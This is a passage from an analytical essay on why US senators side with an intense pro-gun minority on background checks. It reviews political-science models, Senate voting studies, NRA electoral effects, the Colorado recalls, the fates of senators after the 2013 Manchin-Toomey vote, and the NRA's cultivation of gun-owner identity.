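The model gives every group the same chance of knowing how she voted, which probably understates the minority's advantage. People who care about guns are more likely to find out how their senator voted on guns. One member of Congress told the political scientist Richard Fenno that not one voter in 20,000 knew his voting record, except on the one thing that affected that voter. *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters*, by Matějka and Tabellini, concludes that when voters choose what to pay attention to, their selective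 ignorance gives more power to small groups and to voters with extreme preferences.

### How politicians find out who cares

Bouton and colleagues assume that the politician knows how much each group cares. In practice she has to guess, and polls don't help much because people who care a little have a reason to say they care a lot. Hill (2022) models this problem in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*.

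The model has three voters and two candidates who want only votes. Two of the voters want one policy and the third wants the opposite. The candidates know this, but they don't know which voters care a little (an intensity of 1) and which care a lot (some number above 2). Before the candidates take positions, each voter can give up money or time, for example by donating, volunteering or going to a public meeting. The candidates use these actions to revise their guesses about who cares a lot, and then choose their positions.

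A candidate does best to side with the lone voter if that voter's intensity is at least as great as the other two voters' combined. In the earlier example of 850,000 supporters and 100,000 opponents, the opponents would have to care at least 8.5 times as much, on average, as the supporters. The candidates in the model side with a minority because they want votes, not because anyone bribes them or because voters are foolish or badly informed.

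Giving up time or money for a cause is evidence that someone cares about it, because people who barely care won't bother. A senator who sees a hall full of people who gave up a Saturday to talk about guns learns something she couldn't get from a poll. The evidence is stronger when the sacrifice is bigger for that person, so a $1,000 donation from a billionaire is much weaker evidence of intensity than the same donation from someone living paycheck to paycheck.

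Hill finds several stable patterns of behaviour in this model. In one, only the minority takes action. Majority voters who care intensely stay quiet because they usually get their way without doing anything. This pattern can last only if fewer than about three in ten voters care intensely. In another pattern, everyone who cares intensely takes action, whichever side they are on.

Suppose two voters form a majority against one, and each has a 25 percent chance of caring intensely. If people on both sides act, the minority wins only when its voter cares intensely and neither majority voter does, which happens about 14 percent of the time. If only the minority acts, it wins whenever its voter cares intensely, which is 25 percent of the time. In 44 percent of those wins, at least one majority voter cared just as much, and the majority would have won if politicians had known. So a quiet majority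 may be losing because politicians can't see how much some of its members care.

The model is harder to believe for a large electorate. One person's action can change the result among three voters, but among a million, one more phone call to a senator makes almost no difference, so even people who care intensely would do better to leave the calling to others. One of Hill's two fixes assumes that candidates treat a group as intense only if every member acts, which no real group of gun owners could manage. Habit, identity and organisations such as the NRA seem likelier reasons why so many gun owners call.

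The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators consider more than the people who are paying attention. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Arnold*, they also consider "potential preferences", the opinions that inattentive people would form if somebody roused them. Legislators estimate how many of these people there are, which side they would take and how likely someone is to rouse them. They also give extra weight to their most consistent supporters. People are easier to rouse if a law affects them strongly, soon and close to home, and if there is an "instigator", an articulate person who will complain loudly about it.

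Background checks do badly by these criteria. If a check prevents a murder, nobody knows whose life it saved, so nobody votes out of gratitude. But a gun owner who has to visit a dealer before a private sale knows which law requires the trip, and the NRA is ready to remind him at election time. In 2013 supporters had instigators too, the Newtown parents. Arnold's point also changes how to read the 1 percent in the example. When a senator votes on the bill, she has to guess what that figure will be in the autumn of an election year, after both sides have advertised.

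Arnold described how leaders can protect legislators from these voters, for example by putting an unpopular provision in a huge bill so that nobody can trace it to a single vote. The April 2013 vote was recorded and covered only background checks, so these voters could see how each senator voted.

### When intensity should stop mattering

Intensity gives a minority no advantage if an equally strong minority opposes it. Bouton and colleagues think abortion is such an issue, because committed voters on the two sides are about equal in number and care about equally. A senator who pleases one side loses as many votes as she gains, so she might as well vote as she prefers. They therefore predict that approaching elections should change senators' votes on guns but not on abortion. On environmental laws, where the committed minority favours regulation, Republicans should be the ones who give way.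 (They found all three patterns in Senate votes.)

The effect should also be weaker for senators who are retiring, because they have no votes to lose, and for those in safe seats. A swing of 13,000 votes would defeat a senator who expected to win by 10,000 but not one who expected to win by 200,000.

The mechanism also doesn't change the vote of a politician who already agrees with the minority. Bouton and colleagues assume that senators' own preferences follow their party's line, so Republicans are already pro-gun and have no reason to change their votes before an election. The model can explain why a few Democrats voted against the Manchin-Toomey amendment, but it attributes the 41 Republican votes that blocked the amendment to preference or party loyalty.

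The same arithmetic might explain some of the Republican votes if those senators were worried about a primary. To continue the invented example, suppose 300,000 people vote in a Republican primary, including 200,000 who favour the bill and 80,000 who oppose it. If each side is as willing to switch as before, a yes vote loses the senator 12,000 votes and saves 2,000. The net loss is 10,000 out of 300,000, or about 3 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in the general election. This would fit with Republican senators voting in line with the views of their gun-owning and Tea Party supporters rather than those of Republicans in general.

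Party loyalty among voters can also make intensity irrelevant. A gun owner who would never vote for a Democrat can't punish a Democratic senator by withholding his vote, however much he cares. The 15 percent in the example counts only people whose votes the senator could lose. If most committed gun owners already vote Republican, that share may be small for a Democrat even in a state with many gun owners.

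Finally, politicians may not calculate this way. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators were no more likely to vote with the majority of their constituents if they represented a competitive district, could run for re-election or received a lot of media attention. He concluded that they mostly follow their own ideology. This finding is evidence against theories in which elections push politicians towards the majority. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Bouton and colleagues, who expect electoral pressure to push politicians away from the majority on some issues. But if most legislators vote for what they believe, voters with intense views change fewer legislative votes than the arithmetic implies, and who wins the seat matters more than how much the winner worries about the next election.

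### Should an intense minority win?

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, made this a central question of democratic theory in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He thought people who accept majority rule when both sides care about an issue equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a large minority strongly prefers the other. He blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about slavery in the western lands. He didn't think a constitution could solve the problem. According to Wikisum's notes on the book, he found that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate did so.

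A likely reason is that supermajority rules protect minorities whether or not they care much about the issue. The Senate's 60-vote threshold blocked the concealed-gun amendment as well as background checks.

Henry Mayo, another theorist of democracy, conceded that it would offend fair play for a lukewarm 50 percent plus one to overrule a passionate 50 percent minus one, though he called those terms artificial. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, complained that Dahl gave no ethical reason for setting majority rule aside in such cases. They imagined two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of them don't mind much, and the fourth is tired and badly wants to stay in and talk. Letting him have his way seems fair and likely to avoid a quarrel. But Kendall and Carey denied that "intense preferences should get the green light just because they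 are intense". They wanted a political system in which people can anticipate how strongly others will react, partly because a government becomes unstable when it loses the cooperation of those who care most.

Hill (2022) gives minorities a stronger defence in his book *Frustrated Majorities*. He argues that a majority's defeat need not be a failure of democracy, because politicians who represent their constituents well will sometimes side with a minority that cares more. He supports this with a model that calculates total welfare, the benefit all voters get from the policy minus what they spend on political action. When intense voters on both sides act, political action raises total welfare if intense voters care more than five times as much as the others. The majority is always worse off, but in that case the minority gains more than the majority loses.

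This applies to guns only if intensity measures how much a voter has at stake, and it may not. Someone who will be shot next year with a gun bought without a check has an enormous stake in the law, but he doesn't know it, so he doesn't call his senator or switch his vote. A gun owner who wrongly believes that the law would create a registry may do both. Politicians who respond to intensity will respond to the gun owner's mistake and overlook the future victim.

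Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) raised other doubts in a review also titled *Frustrated Majorities*. They called the model well constructed but questioned whether it describes real politics. Hill assumes that candidates know what voters want but not how much they care. The reviewers thought the reverse could easily be true, since politicians see the letters and donations but often misjudge what the majority thinks. If so, a politician may side with a minority because she mistakes it for the majority, which is harder to call good representation. They also asked what to conclude about people who lack the means to take political action. And they thought Hill underrated institutions, because much of the majority's frustration comes from the uneven spread of opinion across congressional districts.

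In *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, Hill answered that candidates would sometimes side with an intense minority even if they knew exactly what voters want and how much they care. This holds in his model, but it doesn't show that real politicians who side with minorities are well informed. He added that he doesn't necessarily think frustrated majorities are good, and that harm to others, such as a protest that turns violent, would weaken the welfare argument.

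The reviewers' most practical objection was that nobody may be able to measure intensity well enough to predict when a majority will lose. If the only evidence that a minority cares more is that it won, the theory can explain any result afterwards. Bouton and colleagues partly avoid this problem because election dates and many retirements are public before a vote, so their predictions about which senators will change sides, and when, can be tested.

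## Do senators side with gun voters, and do they lose if they do not?

US senators serve six-year terms, and about a third face re-election every two years, so when the Senate votes on a gun bill, some are months from an election and others are five years away. A senator's place in this cycle has nothing to do with her views on guns. If the senators closest to an election vote differently from the rest, the election is probably the reason.

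Bouton and colleagues tested their claim that politicians give way to gun voters as election day approaches. They used 15 Senate votes on guns from 1994 to 2012, taken from lists kept by Gun Owners of America, a lobby that considers the NRA too soft. They kept only votes on which the lobby wanted senators to vote yes. Some would have expanded gun rights, such as the vote on John Thune's 2009 amendment to let people carry concealed guns across state lines. Others would have killed a gun-control proposal, such as the vote on a 1999 motion to set aside Frank Lautenberg's plan for background checks at gun shows.

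### How much Democrats shift

Democratic senators in the last two years of their terms were 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote pro-gun than Democrats earlier in their terms. When Bouton and colleagues compared each senator only with herself at other times in her career, the difference was about 10 points. Republicans' votes didn't change significantly in either comparison.

Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, cast 11 of these votes and took the pro-gun side once, in 2008, on the only one he cast within two years of an election. *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013), an early version of the study, gives Tom Daschle of South Dakota as another example. He voted against the gun lobby in 1993 and 1995, sided with it on two of four votes in 1998, when he was up for re-election, and opposed it again on all four votes in 1999.

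The second comparison follows the same senators over time, so its result can't be explained by gun votes happening to come up when pro-gun Democrats were facing election. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a true shift of anywhere from about 2 to 19 points. Most of the estimates that compare different senators are statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

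The choice of votes also limits the study. It leaves out votes on which Gun Owners of America wanted senators to vote no, because many were uncontroversial (a 1999 amendment on trigger locks passed 78 to 20). It would therefore have excluded a vote on the Manchin-Toomey amendment. The early version offers some reassurance, because the pro-gun shift among senators as a whole survived when the economists added two 1993 votes and when they used a list of gun votes compiled by Project Vote Smart, a non-profit that tracks candidates' records.

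### Where the shift should disappear, and does

If senators become more pro-gun near the end of their terms because they fear losing, those who are retiring or hold safe seats shouldn't change. Democrats who were running again became 8 to 12 points more pro-gun in that period, while retiring Democrats showed no significant change. Democrats with safe seats, meaning they had won their last election by more than about 42 points, moved by 0 to 4 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Democrats without safe seats moved by 9 to 12 points.

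The result for retiring senators is weaker than it sounds because the gun data include only 14 of them. The estimates are so noisy that in some versions of the analysis it is hard to rule out a shift as large as other senators', though most are in the opposite direction, towards gun control. The result for safe seats also rests on 14 senators, but those estimates are consistently small.

Abortion votes also showed no election effect, as expected. Across 51 votes from 1997 to 2012, neither party's senators changed how they voted as elections approached. Bouton and colleagues attribute this to committed voters on both sides offsetting each other. But Republicans and Democrats were more than 70 points apart on abortion, against about 42 on guns, so senators may have been less willing to move on abortion regardless of electoral incentives.

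On 397 environmental votes, Republicans rather than Democrats moved, as predicted, by 1.3 to 2.2 points towards regulation. This effect is tiny, but it is hard to explain by a general tendency of Democrats to drift rightward before elections. That tendency could otherwise account for the gun result.

The last prediction was that a Democrat would change sides only where the gun minority was neither very small nor very large. To measure its size, the economists counted subscriptions to *American Rifleman* and *American Hunter*, two NRA magazines, per 1,000 residents. This is closer to a count of NRA members than of gun owners, which suits a theory about people who care intensely.

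The shift appeared only in states with middling readership. It peaked at an estimated 10 to 16 subscriptions per 1,000 people, and the average was just under 11. Democrats had little reason to move in states with low readership, such as California and New Jersey.

### Why predicting 93 of 99 votes proves less than it seems

One of the two numbers that drew attention to the early version of the study was the size of the shift. A column on VoxEU (2013), a site where economists summarise their research, reported that Democrats were 15.3 to 18.9 percent more likely to vote pro-gun near an election. These are relative increases, not percentage points. In the early paper's main estimates, the chance of a pro-gun vote rose by 6.1 to 7.5 percentage points from a starting level of 37 to 40 percent, an increase of 16.6 to 18.9 percent. The published version found a shift of similar size.

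The other number was a prediction. The economists had estimated their model on votes up to 2010, and when they applied it to the Manchin-Toomey vote in 2013, it got 93 of 99 senators right. (They left out Harry Reid.)

A simpler rule, that every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, does nearly as well. It gets 91 of 99 senators right, because four Democrats and four Republicans voted against their party. The full model, which uses information about states, senators and election dates, gets only two more right. The party rule also predicts the total exactly, at 54 to 45, because its eight errors cancel out. The model predicted 51 to 48. (The VoxEU column compares the model's prediction with an actual result of 53 to 46, but the roll call without Reid was 54 to 45.)

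Election dates may not have contributed even those two. The model also includes the senator's state, age and campaign contributions, and in the published estimates the gap between the parties is four to six times the size of the election effect. A shift of 7 to 10 points changes the prediction only for a senator whom the other factors already put close to fifty-fifty. The model can therefore predict votes well without explaining much about why senators cast them.

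The effect would probably have changed only one or two votes in 2013, since it is a 10-point shift and 15 Democrats were expected at the time to run in 2014. The amendment was six votes short. Three of the 15 voted no (Baucus, Begich and Pryor), compared with one of the other 39 Democrats (Heitkamp), again leaving out Reid. The six Democrats who had already said they were leaving all voted yes, including Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia and Tim Johnson of South Dakota, both from states with high gun ownership. The theory predicts this pattern, though Baucus fits it less well because he announced his retirement six days after voting no.

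Other researchers think money and organisation explain more. *Gun Money Predicts Congressional Voting Better Than Party Alone*, from the economics institute INET, reports the result in its title. But gun groups give money to politicians who already agree with them, so contributions could predict votes well without changing any. In the early version of Bouton and colleagues' paper, senators who received more gun-rights money voted more pro-gun, but individual senators didn't vote differently when they received more. Contributions varied little within a senator's career, so comparing a senator's votes over time isn't a strong test either.

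*Loaded Chambers* (Iwasaki, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) finds that between 80 and 90 percent of people support universal background checks in 36 states, but only eight of those states have adopted them. It calls this and similar patterns for other gun laws "unequivocal evidence" that organised interests, rather than constituents' preferences, drive gun policy. That claim is too strong. Background checks that polled at 85 percent won only 50 percent of the vote in Nevada and 48 percent in Maine, and a Republican-controlled legislature might reject them without any lobbying.

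### Did the NRA win the 1994 election?

The shift among Democrats reflects what senators expect to happen to them, and they may or may not be right. Most of their fear goes back to the 1994 election. Congress had passed the Brady Act in 1993 and banned many semi-automatic rifles in September 1994 as part of President Bill Clinton's crime bill. That November, the Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years. Clinton wrote in his memoir that the NRA "had a great night" and had beaten both Tom Foley, the first Speaker to lose his seat in more than a century, and Jack Brooks, a senior Texas congressman. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, traces to that election an "Iron Law" of American politics, under which only legislators with safe seats could dare to cross the NRA.

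Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua noted in *The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections* (2004) that most research finds interest groups have a negligible effect on election results, while stories of the NRA's influence abound, especially about 1994. To see what an NRA endorsement added, they modelled each party's share of the vote in contested House races in 1994 and 1996.

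A gun-law blog and a liberal journalist give different accounts of how much NRA endorsements help candidates. According to the blog, Arms and the Law (2007), every 10,000 NRA members in a district were associated with a 5 percent gain for the NRA-endorsed candidate in 1994. Challengers gained more than incumbents, and Republicans more than Democrats. In ThinkProgress' *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part III*, the journalist Paul Waldman reports a gain of about 2 points for endorsed Republican challengers in 1994, almost none for other endorsed candidates that year, and almost none for anyone in 1996. He says his own analysis of congressional elections from 2004 to 2010 found much the same.

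Both figures could be accurate summaries of different calculations, but the first implies a much bigger effect. The NRA later had about 4 million members, or roughly 9,000 for each House district, which at the blog's rate would have been worth more than 4 points in an average race. The lower figure is safer because districts with many NRA members tend to be rural and conservative, and such districts were moving to the Republicans in 1994 for many reasons. Some of the apparent NRA effect is probably due to those other reasons.

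Two points can decide a close race. If the endorsed candidate takes them from her opponent, the margin moves by 4. Waldman counted nine NRA-endorsed challengers who won by 4 points or fewer in 1994, according to *The Hazards of Conflating The NRA With Gun Owners*, a post on the liberal site Daily Kos. Republicans won 230 House seats that year and needed 218 for a majority, so they would still have had a majority, with 221 seats, without those nine.

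The individual cases are less clear. Foley lost by about 2 points, so Clinton may well have been right about him, but Foley had also angered voters by suing to overturn his state's new term-limits law. Brooks lost by about 6 points, more than an effect of this size would explain.

The NRA's record of picking winners is much weaker evidence than these estimates. The American Prospect's *Political Snipers* reports, citing former NRA officials and consultants from both parties, that Republicans gave the NRA polling data and lists of vulnerable Democrats before the 1994 election. Tanya Metaksa, the NRA's chief lobbyist, denied any behind-the-scenes coordination. If the account is right, the NRA targeted many of the Democrats it "beat" because they were already losing.

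Even if NRA endorsements move few votes, gun owners may still hurt a senator at the polls. An endorsement can change a vote only if the voter learns something from it, and a gun owner who already knew that his congressman had voted for the rifle ban didn't need the NRA to remind him. Exit polls from the 1994 governors' races fit this. Gun owners voted as a distinct group, especially in close races and in states with strict gun laws, and NRA endorsements seemed to make little difference. The studies of endorsements may therefore have measured only the smaller part of a senator's electoral risk.

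### The Colorado recalls

In March 2013 Colorado's Democratic legislature required background checks for nearly all gun sales and banned new magazines holding more than 15 rounds. Gun owners then collected enough signatures to force recalls, early votes on whether to remove a legislator, against John Morse, the president of the state senate, and Angela Giron, a senator from Pueblo. On 10 September voters removed both, the first state legislators recalled in Colorado's history. Evie Hudak, a third Democratic senator facing a recall campaign, resigned in November so that her party could appoint her successor and keep its one-seat majority.

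The recalls of Morse and Giron are the clearest case of gun voters punishing politicians for background checks, with almost no other factors to confuse the result. The two lost even though their supporters had much more money, including $350,000 from Michael Bloomberg.

Morse's recall depended heavily on who voted. About 18,000 people did, and he lost by just over 300 votes, so roughly 9,000 people, or 6 percent of the district's residents, were enough to remove him. Most Coloradans normally voted by mail, but a court ruling about candidates' filing deadlines had left too little time to send everyone a ballot, so people had to vote in person. Such an election favors a small group that cares a great deal. But turnout explains Giron's defeat less convincingly, since she lost by 12 points in a district that Obama had carried easily.

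Democrats won both seats back in November 2014, when many more people voted. John Hickenlooper, the governor who had signed the laws, was re-elected the same day, and the laws stayed in force. Term limits would have forced Morse out in early 2015 anyway.

Americans can't recall a US senator. The closest equivalent is a party primary, which also has low turnout. A Republican senator from a state with many gun owners has more reason to fear the primary than the general election.

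### What happened to the senators of 2013

Polls taken just after the Manchin-Toomey vote suggested that senators would lose support for voting no. Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire was the only north-eastern senator to oppose the amendment. Public Policy Polling, a firm that works for Democrats, found that her approval in the state fell from 48 percent in October 2012 to 44 percent in April 2013, while her disapproval rose from 35 percent to 46 percent. Half of voters said her vote made them less likely to support her. In Pennsylvania, Quinnipiac University found that 48 percent of voters approved of Pat Toomey, who co-sponsored the amendment, and 30 percent disapproved. That was the highest approval it had recorded for him.

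People who were never going to support a senator may still say yes when asked whether a vote makes them less likely to support her. The drop in approval is better evidence, but the election was more than three years away.

The fairest comparison among Democrats is between senators who needed Republican votes to win reelection. Twelve Democrats represented states that Mitt Romney won in the 2012 presidential election, and nine of them ran again. The last column gives Obama's 2012 margin in each state.

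| Senator | State | 2013 vote | Next election | Result | Obama in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pryor | Arkansas | No | 2014 | Lost by 17 | Lost by 24 |
| Begich | Alaska | No | 2014 | Lost by 2 | Lost by 14 |
| Heitkamp | North Dakota | No | 2018 | Lost by 11 | Lost by 20 |
| Landrieu | Louisiana | Yes | 2014 | Lost by 12 | Lost by 17 |
| Hagan | North Carolina | Yes | 2014 | Lost by 2 | Lost by 2 |
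| Donnelly | Indiana | Yes | 2018 | Lost by 6 | Lost by 10 |
| McCaskill | Missouri | Yes | 2018 | Lost by 6 | Lost by 9 |
| Manchin | West Virginia | Yes | 2018 | Won by 3 | Lost by 27 |
| Tester | Montana | Yes | 2018 | Won by 4 | Lost by 14 |

All three senators who voted no lost, and so did four of the six who voted yes. On average, those who voted no did about 9 points better than Obama had done in their states, and those who voted yes about 10. There is no clear sign that voting yes hurt these Democrats much. But nine senators are far too few to detect an effect of 2 or 3 points, particularly when one of them, Manchin, did 30 points better than Obama. Those who voted no may also have been in more danger to begin with, and might have lost by more if they had voted yes.

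Voting no at least gave Pryor material for an advertisement. When Bloomberg's group, Mayors Against Illegal Guns, attacked him on television for the vote, Pryor responded with his own advertisement telling Arkansans that the mayor of New York was after him.

Nine Republican senators represented states that Obama had won. Three voted yes (Collins, Kirk and Toomey), and two of them won their next race. Six voted no, and four of them won theirs. Ayotte, who voted no, lost by about 1,000 votes out of more than 700,000. With a margin that small, her vote on background checks could easily have lost her the seat, but so could nearly anything else she did.

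Toomey won by 1.4 points in the same year. Gabrielle Giffords, the former congresswoman who was shot in 2011, endorsed him through her gun-control group, and the NRA, which had once rated him "A", did not. Yet Toomey, who wrote the background-check amendment, and Ayotte, who helped to defeat it, both finished within a point of Donald Trump's margin in their states. If voters rewarded Toomey or punished Ayotte, the effect was much smaller than that of party.

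### Gun-control candidates in gun-owning places

Manchin and Tester are the best evidence that a politician can support background checks and still win where many people own guns. Both won in 2018, five years after voting yes, in West Virginia and Montana, which have some of the highest rates of gun ownership in the country. Both also had long records of supporting gun rights on other matters. Voters who had seen Manchin shoot a climate bill with a rifle in a 2010 campaign advertisement may have been more forgiving of his vote than they would have been of a liberal's.

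House races offer a few more cases, though nobody has a good count of gun owners by district. In Georgia, Lucy McBath, whose teenage son had been shot dead in an argument over loud music, campaigned mainly on gun control in 2018 and won a suburban Atlanta seat that Republicans had held since the 1970s. She won again by a wider margin in 2020. Kendra Horn, who supported universal background checks, won a seat around Oklahoma City in 2018, voted for a bill to require them in 2019 and lost in 2020. But Collin Peterson of rural Minnesota, one of only two Democrats to vote against that bill, also lost in 2020, by 13 points.

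McBath's district had many college graduates who were leaving the Republican Party under Trump, and they might have elected any reasonable Democrat. Still, her victories show that a candidate could win in a Southern state while campaigning openly for gun control, which the Iron Law would not have predicted.

### What a cautious senator acts on

The measured effects are small. The best estimate is that an NRA endorsement added about 2 points, for some candidates in one unusually good year. The later races of the senators who voted in 2013 are consistent with no effect or a modest one in either direction. Colorado voters did punish legislators heavily, but in low-turnout recall elections, which US senators cannot face. The gun lobby's reputation for defeating politicians is much bigger than these effects, and it became tied to the 1994 election, which the Republicans would have won anyway.

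A cautious senator will probably act on the reputation. Hagan lost by less than 2 points, so an effect too small for political scientists to detect could still defeat a senator in a race that close. A senator also has less to gain than to lose by defying gun voters, because a supporter of background checks who approves of her vote was probably going to vote for her anyway. The bill may also fail however she votes. In 2013 no single Democrat could have saved it, so a Democrat from Arkansas who voted for it would have taken the risk without changing the outcome.

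The staff of such a senator would need to believe only that the NRA might reduce her vote by a point or two, not that it had won the 1994 election. Truthout's *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part II*, which disputes the group's reputation for dominance, concedes that many Democrats as well as Republicans want its endorsement because they believe it brings volunteers as well as approval.

Senators also help preserve gun voters' reputation for punishing opponents by acting on it. Most politicians who cross gun voters have safe seats or are about to retire, so their example doesn't persuade senators in close races. Those senators mostly vote the cautious way, and when one of them wins, her colleagues can credit that vote. Few senators have, like Manchin and Tester, crossed gun voters and then faced a close race, and a senator who votes no never finds out whether she would have lost after voting yes.

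## How did the NRA turn gun owners into single-issue voters?

Cautious senators act on the belief that many gun owners will vote on guns alone. Survey researchers have tried to count such voters since the 1970s, and most gun owners don't seem to have voted that way. The NRA spent decades trying to turn more gun owners into single-issue voters.

### Strong feelings and letters to Congress

The General Social Survey, an academic poll, has asked Americans since 1972 whether the law should require a police permit to buy a gun. At least 70 percent have said yes every time, but Congress has never passed such a law. In 1977 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser wrote about this as the "gun control paradox".

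*Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) reports a national survey in which opponents of gun permits were much more likely than supporters to have written to a public official about permits or given money to an organisation concerned with them. Supporters felt slightly more strongly about the issue than opponents did, contrary to the usual view that opponents felt much more strongly.

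Opponents of gun permits who thought the issue was very important tended to act on it, while supporters who thought so mostly didn't. Schuman and Presser suspected that the opponents were better organised.

Schuman had the questions asked again in 2011. According to Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox*, 57 percent of respondents favoured permits and 43 percent opposed them. Thirteen percent of the opponents had both written to an official and given money, compared with 3 percent of the supporters. That is about 5.6 percent of all respondents against 1.7 percent, so about three opponents did both for every supporter who did. The political scientist John Sides compared the two surveys in Washington Monthly and found a wider gap in activism between opponents and supporters in 2011 than in 1978, although the pollsters had reached people in different ways.

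After Newtown, the Pew Research Center asked similar questions at Schuman's suggestion. It divided people by whether they thought it more important to protect gun rights or to control gun ownership. These are the results from May 2013, in Pew Research Center's *Broad Support for Renewed Background Checks Bill, Skepticism about Its Chances* (2013):

| | Gun rights more important | Gun control more important |
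|---|---|---|
| Ever gave money to a group that takes a position on guns | 25% | 6% |
| Gave money in the past six months | 12% | 3% |
| Ever contacted a public official about gun policy | 16% | 11% |
| Contacted one in the past six months | 11% | 9% |
| Signed a petition in the past six months | 10% | 8% |
| Would not vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on guns | 41% | 31% |

The two sides had contacted officials at nearly the same rate since Newtown. In January, 15 percent of the gun-rights side and 8 percent of the gun-control side had ever contacted an official, according to Pew Research Center's *In Gun Control Debate, Several Options Draw Majority Support*. By May the gun-control side had narrowed that gap, but the gun-rights side still led by about four to one in giving money.

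The figures on money probably overstate how much gun-rights supporters cared. A man who joined the NRA for the magazine, or because his shooting club expected it, could truthfully say he had given money to a group that takes a position on gun policy. The gap between the two sides is better evidence that the gun-rights side had an organisation many people paid to belong to.

NRA members were more active than other gun owners. In Schuman's 2011 survey, 34 percent of the opponents who had both written and given money were members, compared with 4 percent of the other opponents. Pacific Standard's *These Charts Help Explain NRA Politics* reports a Pew finding that about 46 percent of gun owners in the NRA had contacted an official about gun policy, while 15 percent of owners outside it had. Some of this must be because people who already care about gun laws join the NRA. And about two-thirds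 of the most active opponents in 2011 weren't members.

### How many people vote on guns alone

Pew's 41 percent and 31 percent are shares of two camps of almost equal size (48 and 50 percent of the public). So about 20 percent of Americans put gun rights first and said they would reject a candidate over guns, while about 15 percent put gun control first and said the same. The gun-rights side had an advantage, but a much smaller one than the phrase "intense minority" suggests.

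The difference came almost entirely from gun owners. Among owners who put gun rights first, 52 percent would reject a candidate who disagreed with them, compared with 26 percent of the few owners who favoured gun control. In homes without guns, the two groups were nearly equal, at 32 and 33 percent.

Other polls from the period found no such difference. A HuffPost commentary disputed the intensity gap, arguing that single-issue voters were equally common in households with and without guns. The Washington Post-ABC poll had found the same. These polls counted everyone who lived with a gun, including people who didn't own one themselves. Pew separated owners from the rest, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

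Gallup has the longest series of polls on the subject. Most people choose its middle answer, that guns are "one of many important factors". The table gives the percentages for registered voters.

| Date | Would vote only for a candidate who shares their views on guns | One of many important factors | Not a major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | 14% | 65% | 19% |
| June 1999 | 15% | 63% | 21% |
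| May 2000 | 11% | 64% | 23% |
| October 2015 | 26% | 54% | 17% |
| October 2017 | 24% | 61% | 12% |
| October 2024 | 29% | 51% | 17% |

Gallup didn't ask the question between 2000 and 2015, so this series can't show whether there were more single-issue voters in 2013 than in 2000, or whether Newtown changed anything.

In 2000, the NRA was campaigning against Al Gore and had a reputation as the strongest lobby in Washington. But only 13 percent of gun owners answered as single-issue voters on guns, as did 10 percent of people without guns, according to Security Magazine's *More Voters Say Gun Control is a Factor in Selecting Political Candidates*. By 2017 the figures had risen to 30 and 20 percent (Gallup 2017). The growth came late and also occurred among people without guns, so the NRA can't have been the only cause.

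The NRA's influence could still have depended on a small share of gun owners. It had about 4 million members in 2004, and Gallup's figures imply that more than 60 million Americans owned guns, so at most about one owner in fifteen belonged. An organisation of that size can frighten a senator in a close race even if all the other owners vote on the economy.

Many voters who put gun rights first also liked the idea of background checks. In Pew's May survey, 48 percent of the public put gun rights first and 81 percent favoured wider checks, so at least 29 percent did both. To turn these people against the Manchin-Toomey amendment, the NRA had to persuade them that a bill whose main idea they liked was an attack on gun owners.

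### A threatened identity

The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues in *Firepower* (2021), as summarised in a Central Maine column, that the NRA's great achievement was to make gun ownership a social identity, a group that people belong to and use to describe who they are. For decades it told gun owners that they were "reputable, honest, patriotic citizens who are self-sufficient and love freedom", and that politicians, journalists and lawyers were unfairly attacking them. Someone who thinks of himself this way will take a proposed gun law personally, even if complying would take him only an hour at a dealer's shop.

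Lacombe's main evidence is a large collection of editorials that *American Rifleman* published between 1930 and 2008, and letters about gun control that readers sent to four major newspapers in the same period. Using software and his own reading, he looked for language that described gun owners as one kind of person and their opponents as another. The editorials used such language regularly, and letter writers who opposed gun control described themselves in similar terms. Letter writers who supported gun control had no comparable way of talking about themselves. When the editorials called for political action, they tended to describe gun owners as under threat.

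The similarity between the editorials and the letters is consistent with the NRA having taught gun owners to think of themselves this way. But the editors could also have picked up the language from NRA members, and some letter-writers may have followed the magazine's advice on what to say. The texts are better evidence that the NRA and its supporters shared an identity than that the NRA created it.

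The NRA was unusually well placed to spread such ideas because most of its contact with gun owners had nothing to do with politics. It trained people to shoot, certified instructors, ran competitions and had thousands of affiliated clubs. For much of the twentieth century, the army sold cheap surplus rifles to civilians, but only to NRA members, a condition that a federal court struck down in 1979. People might join to get a rifle or a place on a range, and then receive a monthly magazine with reports on what Congress was planning.

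These benefits also solved what economists call the free-rider problem. If the NRA defeats a bill, every gun owner gains, including those who never paid dues, so a selfish owner would let others pay. But only members got the magazine, insurance or a rifle, and people who joined for these things also paid for the lobbying.

### From marksmanship to politics

The NRA began in 1871 as an organisation to improve marksmanship. When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, the NRA's head, Franklin Orth, disliked some of its provisions but thought that "the sportsmen of America" could live with it. *Gun Politics and Narrative Shift*, a history by The Opportunity Agenda, an advocacy group that sympathises with gun control, describes how his stance angered some members, who thought the NRA should spend less effort on target shooting and more on fighting gun laws.

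In 1977, the NRA's leaders were planning to move its headquarters from Washington to Colorado and concentrate on sport and conservation. At that year's annual meeting in Cincinnati, dissidents used the members' votes to remove them and install Harlon Carter, who wanted to oppose gun control without compromise. Membership tripled under the new leadership, according to The Opportunity Agenda, and in 1980 the NRA endorsed a presidential candidate, Ronald Reagan, for the first time.

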